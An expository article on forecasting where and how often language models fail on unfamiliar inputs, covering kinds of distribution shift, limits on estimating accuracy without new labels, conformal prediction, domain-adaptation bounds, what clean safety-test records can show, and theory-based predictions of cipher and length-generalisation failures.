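# Predicting Language Model Failures under Distribution Shift

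## What it means to predict a failure on unfamiliar inputs

A language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly estimating how likely each possible next word is, choosing one and adding it. Developers train it by adjusting its internal numbers over a very large body of text until its predictions improve. Before release, they test it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. People then use it on other questions, in other wordings and for other purposes. Predicting failures under distribution shift means working out in advance where and how often the model will fail on these unfamiliar inputs.

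For decades, researchers in natural language processing (the branch of computing that deals with human language) mostly tested models by splitting one collection of data at random, training on one part and testing on the other. The two parts differed only by chance, so these tests avoided the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Scores rose quickly. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, recall that results on GLUE, a popular suite of language tests, were between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 and passed 90 in less than a year. Meanwhile, many studies found that models with top scores did worse on text of another genre, on longer sentences or on slightly different versions of the same problem.

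Models that score about the same on the original test can lose very different amounts of accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained image classifiers to recognise tumour tissue and then tested them on slides from a hospital that had supplied none of the training images. Among classifiers with 95% accuracy on the familiar slides, accuracy on the new ones ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. But on several other image tasks, they found that the two scores were closely related.

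### Distributions and the ways they change

A distribution is a source of examples together with the frequency of each kind of example it yields. All the emails that customers send to a shop in one month form a distribution in this sense. Where inputs have right answers, the usual notation is p(x, y), the probability of meeting input x with right answer y, and it splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

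The factor p(x) is how common each input is, and p(y | x) is how likely y is to be the right answer given the input x. Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs or conditions in a model's training or testing and those in its later use. Miller and colleagues call the distribution the training examples came from "in-distribution" (ID) and the other distribution they test the models on "out-of-distribution" (OOD).

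Suppose the shop tests a language model on its spring emails and puts it to work in December, when the mix of emails may have changed. Say the model answers 98% of delivery questions correctly but only 70% of refund disputes. With nine delivery questions for every dispute, its accuracy is 95.2%. If half the December emails are disputes, accuracy falls to 84%, even though the model handles each type of email as well as before. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this as sub-population shift, in which the groups stay the same and only their proportions change. This is the easiest case for a forecaster, who can calculate the new accuracy from the accuracy within each group and the new proportions. Inputs can also change in ways that reweighting the old groups can't capture, for example through new jargon or another language. Any change in p(x) that leaves p(y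 | x) the same is called covariate shift.

The shop may also have shortened its refund period from 30 days to 14. The December emails could then match the spring ones word for word, and some of the old right answers would be wrong. Most authors call a change in p(y | x) concept shift. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. Time can have the same effect, as when speakers adopt a negative word as slang for something positive, an example from *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025). No method can withstand arbitrary changes of this sort, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out, because they happen outside anything the model learned from. More information in the input often helps. If the shop pastes its new refund policy above each email, the same email no longer has two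 conflicting right answers, and what remains is a covariate shift. (The vocabulary is unsettled. Hupkes and colleagues say "label shift" for a changed p(y | x), whereas Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses that term for a change in how common each answer is.)

Customers may start asking for things that nobody tested, such as help with a legal claim against the courier. An older classifier with a fixed set of labels needed new labels, and usually more training, to handle a new task. A language model takes its task from the prompt and nearly always produces a reply, so new tasks are easy to overlook. If the test results contain no comparable cases, any forecast depends on an assumption about how the new task resembles the old ones.

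The conditions of use can change too. The shop might connect the model to its payment system so that it can issue refunds, or open it to a different group of users. Zhao argues that for language models the target distribution includes interaction protocols and goals as well as static examples. He treats a benchmark as a combination of prompts, formats and scoring rules, any of which may differ in deployment. In a long conversation, most of the input by the fortieth message is the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier answers, so an early mistake becomes part of the text the model has to continue. Because the model's inputs then depend on its behaviour, a fixed list of test questions cannot reproduce them.

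### Out of distribution relative to what

Showing that an input lies outside a model's training distribution requires knowing that distribution, and outsiders do not know it for most leading language models. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists publicly available data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, totaling trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the company wrote to comply with European law, also describes the data by type and quantity. These descriptions are too general to show whether a particular exam question, or a close paraphrase of it, was in the training data.

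In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) judges early compliance with these laws to be broad and vague at best. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave 13 companies an average score of 40 out of 100, compared with 58 a year earlier on an older set of indicators. Training data was among the most opaque subjects, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its own evaluations.

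Outsiders can try to detect from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. *WildTrace* (2026) found that how well these detectors score depends on the comparison texts. If the training texts are mathematics and the comparison texts come from other subjects, a detector can score well just by telling the subjects apart.

Even full disclosure of the training data would not remove the difficulty. Developers train a model in stages, first on a broad body of text and then on narrower material, and a test set can differ from the narrower material but closely resemble something in the broad text. Zhao notes that this can make a model look robust. Many studies take it for granted that their test data differ from the training data. Hupkes and colleagues call this "assumed shift", a category that includes work whose authors could not inspect the training data.

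The practical answer is to name the reference set each time, and researchers choose very different ones. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs cleanly by using a small model trained from scratch instead of a large one. The training data is TinyStories, a collection of stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no spelling mistakes, and the unfamiliar inputs have typos in a chosen share of the words. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), the reference is a specific training set for monitors. A second language model checks that almost all the conversations in an OOD test set have some stated property, such as flattery of the user, and that almost none of the training conversations do.

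Other studies use the term more loosely. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) defines unfamiliar inputs relative to the synthetic data used to train a small classifier, regardless of what the underlying language model may have processed. Those synthetic texts average 98.7 tokens, while the averages of the test sets range from 22.8 to 804.1. In one task from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), passages of 10 to 64 words count as in-distribution and passages of 128 words as out-of-distribution. For a model trained on whole books, a 128-word passage is unfamiliar only compared with the experiment's other prompts, so success on this task is weak evidence that the method would work on typos, flattery or a new language. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar problem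 in research on training mixtures, where out-of-distribution results are hard to compare because studies define a "domain" in different ways.

### Four things one may want to predict

In machine learning, "prediction" commonly means any output of a model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) contrasts this with the scientific sense, a testable expectation about what will happen under specified conditions. Forecasts of model failure are predictions in this scientific sense, and they have at least four possible targets.

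One is average accuracy on a new set of inputs. A buyer who has to choose between two models may need nothing more.

Someone reading a single answer needs to know whether it is correct, and can't tell that from an average accuracy of 90%. Predicting failures on individual inputs lets a system withhold doubtful answers or pass them to a human. But these predictions can seem more useful than they are. Zhao describes a medical classifier that has excellent accuracy on the images it accepts but declines every image from a new scanner, which makes it useless for anyone working with that scanner.

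A third target of prediction is the general rule a model will follow when several rules fit its training data. Zhao gives a toy example with two features. The core feature determines the right answer everywhere, while the spurious feature agrees with the right answer with a probability that varies by environment. If that probability is 1 throughout training, a model that follows the core feature and a model that follows the spurious one give identical answers on every training example and on every test example from the same source. In a new environment where the probability is 0.1, the first model is still always right, while the second is right one time in ten. Someone who knows which rule a model has learned can therefore predict a whole class of errors, including errors on inputs that nobody has written yet.

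The last target is how often an unwanted behaviour will occur, such as lying to a user or giving dangerous instructions. Even tiny rates can matter. A behaviour that appears once in 100,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000, but a service that handles a million conversations a day will produce it about ten times daily. Forecasting these rates therefore requires separate methods.

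Success in predicting one target does not imply success in predicting another. Someone who knows that a model follows a spurious feature still cannot state its average accuracy in a new setting without knowing how often that feature points to the wrong answer there. Even an exact forecast of average accuracy may not reveal a behaviour too rare to move the average.

### Ranking well and being calibrated

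For single inputs, researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated predictor gives each of a set of answers an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% of them are correct.

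Suppose that a language model answers six questions and a separate predictor estimates its chance of success on each.

| Question | Predicted chance of a correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | correct |
| B | 97% | correct |
| C | 95% | wrong |
| D | 94% | correct |
| E | 92% | wrong |
| F | 90% | wrong |

Three correct and three wrong answers make nine pairs. The correct answer has the higher prediction in eight of them, the exception being D against C, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. As a ranking this is good. But the predictions average 94.5% and the model got only half the questions right. Anyone who decides to trust answers with a predicted chance of 90% or more will accept all six. A predictor that gave 50% to every question would match the overall success rate and have an AUROC of 0.5, which makes it useless for picking out the bad answers. (Six questions are far too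 few to judge calibration in practice, but the arithmetic is the same for six thousand.)

Lowering all the probabilities while keeping their order can repair the calibration without changing the AUROC. The right amount depends on the setting, though, and without labelled answers from the new setting there are formal limits on what anyone can guarantee. Confidence scores from ordinary classifiers are known to cause problems on unfamiliar inputs. As Zhao explains, they compare the available options with one another, so the score can be high for an input that fits none of them.

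A high AUROC can also mislead because it depends on which successes and failures are compared. If all the failures were in Swahili and all the successes in English, a predictor that only recognised the language would have an AUROC of 1. AUROC also doesn't measure how common failures are, so it can be the same for a model that fails half the time and one that fails once in a thousand.

### Evidence from inside the model

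Some predictors use only a model's inputs and outputs, and others use its internals, such as its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, for instance to estimate whether the coming answer will be correct. Ablation means disabling or neutralising a component, perhaps by setting its activations to zero, to see how the output changes. A successful probe shows that the activations carry some information, whether or not the model uses it, while an ablation tests whether a component affects the model's behaviour. Neither result establishes what the component represents. Lee and colleagues imagine a system that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor". In its toy training data every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, and one neuron (a single unit of the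 network) controls the choice of the masculine form. That neuron might respond to doctors or to men, and distinguishing the two requires an input unlike the training data, such as a sentence about a female doctor.

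## What can and cannot be guaranteed without labelled data from the new setting

When developers move a model to a new setting, they usually have labelled data from the old one, meaning inputs with their right answers. They have at best unlabelled inputs from the new setting, because finding right answers takes time and often expertise. A large body of theoretical work examines what developers can infer from this data about the model's errors in the new setting. Most of it concerns classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, but the main limit on what developers can infer applies to any model whose answers can be right or wrong.

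### Two worlds with the same inputs

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that nobody can estimate accuracy in a new setting from labelled data from the old setting and unlabelled data from the new one without assuming something about the shift. Their argument compares two possible cases. Suppose the shop has marked its model's replies to the spring emails but not its replies to the December emails. A fifth of the December emails ask for a refund between 15 and 30 days after purchase, and the model grants them all. In the first case, the refund period is still 30 days, and the model's December accuracy is 95%. In the second, the shop has cut the period to 14 days, and accuracy is 75%. The spring results, the December emails and the model's replies are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only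 these must give the same estimate in both. That estimate must be wrong by at least 10 percentage points in one of them, even if the shop collects more unmarked emails.

The general proof works the same way. If the known facts and assumptions leave two possibilities for p(y | x) in the new setting, at least one classifier has a different accuracy under each. Garg and colleagues conclude that estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best possible predictor.

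Two standard assumptions can fit the same unlabelled data equally well, yet one can imply that accuracy has fallen and the other that it has risen. Suppose a crude classifier files an email as a complaint if it contains the word "late" and as a query otherwise. In spring half the emails are complaints, and the word appears in 90% of complaints and 30% of queries, so the classifier is right 80% of the time. In December the share of emails with the word rises from 60% to 84%. Under covariate shift, emails with and without the word are each as likely to be complaints as before, and accuracy falls to 77%. Under label shift, as Garg and colleagues and Zhao use the term, complaints have become more common, but complaints and queries each read as they did before. In that case 90% of the December emails are complaints, and accuracy rises to 88%.

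### When only the mix of inputs changes

Under covariate shift, developers can calculate a model's new accuracy by reweighting its old results. Suppose a model is right on 95% of short inputs and 70% of long ones. If the share of short inputs falls from 80% in the test to 40% in real use, the model's accuracy drops from 90% to 80%.

The general method gives each old test input a weight equal to how much more common it is in the new setting:

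w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

The new error rate is the sum of w(x) over the inputs the model got wrong in the old test, divided by the total number of test inputs. In a test of 1,000 inputs, the model above gets 40 of the 800 short ones wrong and 60 of the 200 long ones. Short inputs have a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and long ones a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted errors add up to 20 + 180 = 200, which is 20% of 1,000.

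Reweighting reduces precision because the result depends heavily on the 200 long inputs. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) use a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500, so the reweighted estimate is about as precise as one from half as many equally weighted inputs.

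The calculation also requires that the right answers have not changed. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) point out in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* that this is impossible to verify statistically from this kind of data. The calculation requires overlap as well, meaning that every kind of input in the new setting had some chance of appearing in the old test. If a tenth of the new inputs are in a language that the test never sampled, p_old(x) is zero for them and the weight is undefined. If accuracy on the other inputs is 80%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 82%.

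For text, even finding the weights is hard. One way is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it gives an input a probability q of being new, the weight is proportional to q/(1 − q). When Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on data with only five variables, one type of classifier sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they capped the probabilities at 0.99. Emails are much easier to tell apart, since a mention of Christmas may reveal the month. The weights can then be enormous for reasons unrelated to how hard an email is to answer. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the alternative of weighting only by groups that matter for the model's errors. Length or topic might work if the model performs as well within each group after the shift as before.

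### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, returns a set of possible answers for each input and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

The simplest form of conformal prediction uses a finished model and some labelled examples that played no part in its training. Each example gets a score for how badly the right answer fits the model's output, such as the distance between the prediction and the truth if the model predicts a number. With 99 examples, the developer takes the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new input, the method returns the set of all answers that score no higher than the threshold. If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the set contains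 the right answer at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is poor, although the sets will then be large.

Under distribution shift the places are no longer equally likely. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by airfoils (wing sections), which they split at random 5,000 times. Their 90% intervals covered 90.2% of ordinary test data, but only 82.2% after they resampled the data to favour some inputs over others. Weighting the scores by w(x) brought coverage back to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. The proof covers only the true weights, and it needs an unchanged p(y | x) and overlap, just as reweighting does. (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the method to label shift.)

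An input that is rare in the old data but common in the new data gets a large weight. Its score is still unknown, so the method treats the score as infinite. If the input's weight exceeds 10% of the total, the threshold for 90% coverage is also infinite, and the prediction set contains every possible answer. That set is certain to include the right answer but doesn't help identify it.

Coverage is also an average, so success on common and easy cases can hide repeated failure on rare ones. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study the stricter requirement that coverage hold for each class of answer separately. Without a restriction on the shift, they too can build two worlds that look the same, although a certain group of new inputs belongs to a given class in only one of them. A method without new labels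 has to include that class for most of the group in both worlds, so its sets are needlessly large in the world where the group does not belong to the class.

A moderate number of labels from the new setting solves this problem. Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least 57 labelled examples per class to set a finite threshold when there are ten classes and the targets are 90% coverage of each class and 95% confidence overall. Halving the permitted error in the thresholds roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses new labels to train a second model that estimates where the old one is still correct.

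### A bound that allows the right answers to change

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, do without the assumption that the right answers stay the same. They consider a class of classifiers that choose between two labels, and they prove a limit on the new error of every classifier h in it. Leaving out a term for the limited number of samples, the limit is:

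new error(h) ≤ old error(h) + d/2 + λ

Two classifiers in the class may disagree more often in one setting than in the other, and half the divergence, d/2, is the largest such difference for any pair. The divergence depends only on the inputs, so unlabelled data are enough to estimate it in principle. The last term, λ, is the sum of the old and new errors of the best joint predictor, the classifier in the class for which that sum is smallest.

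Suppose h has an error of 0.05 in the old setting, d/2 is 0.30, and the best joint predictor has an error of 0.02 in the old setting and 0.03 in the new one, so λ is 0.05. In the old setting, h and the joint predictor can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07 of the inputs. In the new setting, they can disagree on at most 0.30 more, or 0.37 in total. The joint predictor is wrong on 0.03 of the new inputs, so h is wrong on at most 0.37 + 0.03 = 0.40. The bound therefore guarantees only that a classifier with 95% accuracy in the old setting will have at least 60% accuracy in the new one.

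The bound is consistent with the impossibility result because λ contains whatever cannot be learned from the unlabelled data. If the shop changes its refund rule, no classifier that reads only the email can be right both before and after the change, so λ is large. Measuring λ requires labels from the new setting, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of those labels would not need to adapt an old classifier.

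Reducing the divergence does not solve this problem. Zhao describes methods that train a network to represent old and new inputs so similarly that a second classifier cannot tell them apart, and observes that these methods cannot produce a low error if even the best shared classifier performs badly. According to Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, reweighting the training data to resemble the new inputs can increase λ without limit.

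For neural networks, the divergence is usually the bigger problem. A flexible enough class contains two classifiers that agree on all the old inputs and disagree on all the new ones, so d/2 is 1 and the bound allows any error. Finding the worst pair exactly is also impractical, and an approximate search underestimates the divergence, so the resulting figure is no longer a guarantee. Ben-David and colleagues tried a simplified version on Amazon reviews, with linear classifiers that judged whether a review was positive. Their estimate of the distance from book or DVD reviews to clothing reviews was well above 0.5 by itself. Guessing has an error of 0.5, so the bound was too high to be useful. More distant products did have higher errors, though, so the theory helped to rank the shifts.

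Breitholtz and Johansson tabulated 25 bounds of this kind and found that none of the original papers had computed the full value. They then calculated four of them for neural networks that classified digits and chest X-rays. They chose favourable conditions, in which the correct label for each input stayed the same and the data from the two settings overlapped. All four bounds still exceeded 1, the highest possible error rate. Using some of the training data to set up the calculation brought some of them below 1, and the tightest one that needed no new labels relied on reweighting. But Breitholtz and Johansson assumed the weights were known exactly, and the guarantee covers the average of many slightly altered copies of the network, not the network itself. The networks were also far smaller than current language models.

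### Tighter bounds and what they assume

The worst pair of classifiers may have little to do with the model someone wants to use. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) keep that model fixed and train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with it on old inputs and disagree with it on new ones. If the critic disagrees with the model on 2% of old inputs and 25% of new ones, the difference is 23 percentage points. Adding this to a model error of 5% on old inputs gives an upper bound of 28% on its error on new inputs, plus an allowance for sampling.

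The bound is valid if the model's real loss of accuracy is no larger than the critic's disagreement implies. Rosenfeld and Garg find this plausible because the critic is trained to make the model look bad, while the true answers are not chosen to do so. The bound almost always held on a wide range of image benchmarks, even where accuracy fell by as much as 70%. But it would not catch the new refund rule. If the spring and December emails look alike, no critic can agree with the model on one set and disagree on the other, so the bound barely changes while the true error rises sharply. The bound can also fail if the search for a critic is too weak. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that underestimating the disagreement makes the bound look tighter and may make it false.

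Stavropoulos sharpens the classical result by training the classifier for multiaccuracy, a goal from research on algorithmic fairness. This removes the old error from the bound, up to a small tolerance. If the other terms kept their values, the 0.40 above would become about 0.35. But λ remains, and in the worst case it is unavoidable. The same work develops testable learning, in which an algorithm compares old and new inputs and either accepts, certifying the classifier, or rejects. It must accept when the two sets of inputs have the same distribution, so it would accept after a change that affected only the refund rule. The guarantee would still be true because it includes λ, which the algorithm cannot measure. The efficient algorithms so far are for simple classes, such as classifiers that divide the inputs with a single flat boundary.

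Many practical methods give an estimate without a bound. Averaging a model's confidence works if the model is still calibrated on the new inputs. Fitting a line to results from other labelled settings works if the next shift resembles those. Garg and colleagues' estimator, which counts the answers above a confidence threshold, and the linear trends that researchers have found across many models also depend on regularities in past data. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that using any such method means assuming that whatever made it work before will hold again. They compared their bound with three earlier estimators, which were accurate on average but usually overstated accuracy, and overstated it most where the true accuracy was lowest.

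### What a clean test record shows

Safety testers have labels only for the inputs they thought to try. Suppose a model produces no failures in 3,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^3000. This equals 5% when p is about 0.1%, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the result to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) and calculates that ruling out a 1% failure rate at the same confidence takes 299 tests without a failure. Independence matters because 3,000 rewordings of 30 requests provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate requests.

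A test with no observed failures is weak evidence about rare failures. Kaur considers a benchmark of 520 prompts and a model whose failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%. A run with no failures is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower, so it hardly helps to tell them apart. A more discriminating test can provide stronger evidence, but its success rates against safe and unsafe models are hard to know. If an attack succeeds on 90% of attempts against unsafe models and 10% against safe ones, a single failed attempt is as strong evidence that a model is safe as about 4,400 prompts without a failure would be for the lower rate in Kaur's example.

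All of these figures describe only the kinds of input that the testers sampled. Suppose that 2% of real inputs belong to a type that the tests left out, and that the model fails on every one of them. With a failure rate of 0.1% on the rest, the overall rate is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%

or about 21 times the apparent limit. Ten times as many tests of the old kind would lower the first term to about 0.01% and leave the second where it was. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) treats the general case, in which some feature of the inputs is rare in evaluation and common in deployment, so testers hardly ever observe how the model responds to it.

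Unlabelled data help testers find such gaps. A random sample of 149 real inputs has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a type that makes up 2% of all inputs. If someone reads the sample and recognises the type as new, testers can write more cases like it and mark the model's answers. But before release, the only real inputs available may come from users of an earlier product, and the 95% chance then applies to types that make up 2% of those users' inputs.

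## Failures predicted from the training objective and the architecture

Developers who have no labeled data from a new setting still know the model's training objective and architecture, and some researchers have predicted specific failures from these facts alone. One theory, based on the training objective, holds that a system trained to predict text should do worse when the correct answer is text that people rarely write. Another predicts, from the design of the transformer, the network behind nearly all current language models, which tasks a model can learn from short examples and still do correctly on longer ones.

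### Why improbable answers should be harder

Language models spend most of their training predicting the next word of internet text, but people use them for other tasks. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicts that this mismatch lowers accuracy when the task is rare, when the right answer is improbable and, to a lesser degree, when the input is improbable. It predicts this even for deterministic tasks, where the input fixes a single right answer and probability should be irrelevant.

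The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. In rot-13, which uses a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl", and decoding means moving every letter back 13 places. Internet forums use rot-13 to hide spoilers, so it is over 100 times as common online as rot-12, which is no more complex.

A model that looks for the most probable output given its input is in effect maximising a product (the sign ∝ means "is proportional to"):

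P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor on the right is how likely the coded text would be if this output were the original message. The second is how common the output is as text. For a cipher, the first factor should be 1 for the right message and 0 for every other, which would make the second irrelevant. But a trained network's estimates are rarely that exact. Suppose the right message has the word "chanted" where "changed" would be more usual. In rot-13 these are "punagrq" and "punatrq". If the model puts the first factor at 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.02 for "changed", and "changed" is 100 times as common in such a sentence, the products are in the ratio 0.9 to 2 and the model answers "changed". If "changed" were the right word, the model would still answer correctly despite an error of the same size.

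GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, made this mistake. To test the effect more widely, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and finally "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

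The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), covers five models and 11 tasks. On shift ciphers, GPT-4 scored at least 50% for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large collection of web text, and under 3% for each of the other 22. Some of its wrong answers were famous quotations, such as "To be or not to be" for a rot-10 sentence about a doctor and university professor. The formula also accounts for this. If a model cannot decode a text, the first factor is about the same for every output, so the second determines the answer. As predicted, improbable inputs had little effect on most tasks. The exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which a model can do only if they appeared in its training data.

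These results support the predicted order of difficulty. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder than others for language models, not that models cannot handle them. They also chose tasks on which they expected many errors, and they published their predictions together with the results. A stricter test became possible only when a new kind of model appeared.

### Ciphers and step-by-step reasoning

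Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode seven-letter strings in shift ciphers one letter at a time, writing down each step. Its accuracy, which had been zero on most shifts, rose to an average of 32%. But accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer, ranging from 26% for improbable strings like "xcbrouw" to 70% for probable words like "mariner".

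Accuracy also fell as the number of steps per letter grew, a factor missing from the original account. GPT-4 seemed to count in whichever direction was shorter, since it did better on rot-25, which is one step from the original letter, than on rot-20. Accuracy jumped at rot-13 even though that shift requires the most steps, as one would expect if rot-13 appeared often in the training data. GPT-4 was almost perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the reasoning that the cipher required but didn't do it reliably with letters.

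OpenAI trained its next major system, o1, to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version on tasks from their first study, so both the prediction and the tasks predated the model. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. This gap was about as wide as GPT-4's, though o1 was much more accurate overall. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

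Task rarity affected o1 much less. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks, and the difference reappeared only when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, for instance by asking it to sort words that all began with "i". Sometimes only token use differed noticeably. o1 built acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters, but used far more tokens. Training a model to reason changed its accuracy a great deal but left much of the order of difficulty among tasks intact. The theory would not have predicted the figures of 47% or 92%.

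Prompts can change the order too. In *Strategy-Induct* (2026), having a model work out a strategy before doing the task improved accuracy more on uncommon shifts than on common ones, possibly because the strategies explained how to wrap around from one end of the alphabet to the other. A forecaster would also like to know which shifts each model favours, and *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes measuring this with random strings. All shifts are equally plausible explanations of a random string, so a steady preference for one must come from the model.

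These scores are all out of date, because they come from models from 2025 or earlier. The leading models of late 2026 routinely write and run programs, and a few lines of code can decode any shift cipher exactly, however unusual the message. McCoy and colleagues had suggested adding a component that runs code, because running code involves no judgement of probability. The theory remains relevant to tasks that no simple program can do. Altered benchmarks apply a similar idea to familiar exam questions.

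### Programs that a transformer can learn

A model shows length generalisation if it learns a task from short examples and then solves longer ones. Transformers do this on some tasks and fail completely on others. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposed a rule for predicting which tasks they will generalise on.

For each new token, a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which can look up earlier tokens and combine information from them. RASP-L is a small programming language that imitates this process. Each line of a program corresponds to at most one layer, and loops are impossible because the number of layers is fixed. The language also excludes most arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input, because a network that learns such an operation on short inputs has no natural way to extend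 it to longer ones.

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer that has fully learned the short examples will probably handle longer ones under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can do the task at every length.
2. The method is simple enough to write in RASP-L.
3. The training examples are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits them but fails on longer inputs.

The conjecture is based on the idea that training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. It therefore predicts which general rule a model will learn when several fit its training examples.

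Counting should generalise to longer sequences because a short program can do it at any length. The model receives two numbers, say 2 and 5, followed by the sign ">", and has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and an end marker. The program chooses each token using the two numbers and the latest token. If the latest token is ">", it writes the first number. If the latest token equals the second number, it writes the end marker. Otherwise it writes the latest number plus one. Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of up to 50 numbers, and it was nearly perfect on sequences of 100. The start and end points ranged from 0 to 155 in training, so only the length was new. When all the training sequences had the same length, the model did not generalise at all, in line with the third condition.

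Models trained on parity, the task of deciding whether a string such as 0 1 1 0 1 contains an even or odd number of ones, should not generalize to longer strings. The natural method is to keep a running answer and flip it at every one, but this takes one successive step per digit, and the model has a fixed number of layers. The alternative is to count all the ones at once and check whether the total is even, but long strings involve totals larger than any in training. The trained models did no better than chance on strings five or more tokens longer than the training examples.

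Whether a model's ability to copy strings generalizes depends on whether tokens repeat. If every token in a string is different, the model can find the token it has just written in the original and copy the one after it. This method fails with only two symbols, because each appears many times and the model can't tell which occurrence it has reached. As predicted, the models generalized when copying strings of distinct tokens but not strings of two symbols.

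Many of these results were already known, so the better evidence comes from changes that Zhou and colleagues designed using the conjecture. For parity, they had the model write down the running parity after each 1, with markers to help it find its place, so that each new token needed only a single step. Most models trained on strings longer than 35 then became perfect at length 50. For addition, they added similar markers and reversed the digits of the answer, so that the model could carry from right to left as people do. Most models trained on more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers, even with the longest possible chains of carrying. Writing down intermediate steps made performance worse on a third task, finding the most common symbol in a string. That task has a short program, but the written steps they chose did not.

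Applying the rule still depended on programming skill, because failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) suggests that even when a short program exists, training might not find it easily, because a large network starts out mixing many computations chaotically.

### A version with proofs

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced RASP-L with an extended form of C-RASP, a language with an exact definition. Its programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add or subtract the counts, and compare them. A program needs two counts and one comparison to decide whether a string of any length contains more a's than b's. They could also prove that no program exists for some tasks, including parity and a version of the "flip-flop" task,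 which is to decide whether the last letter other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is a b.

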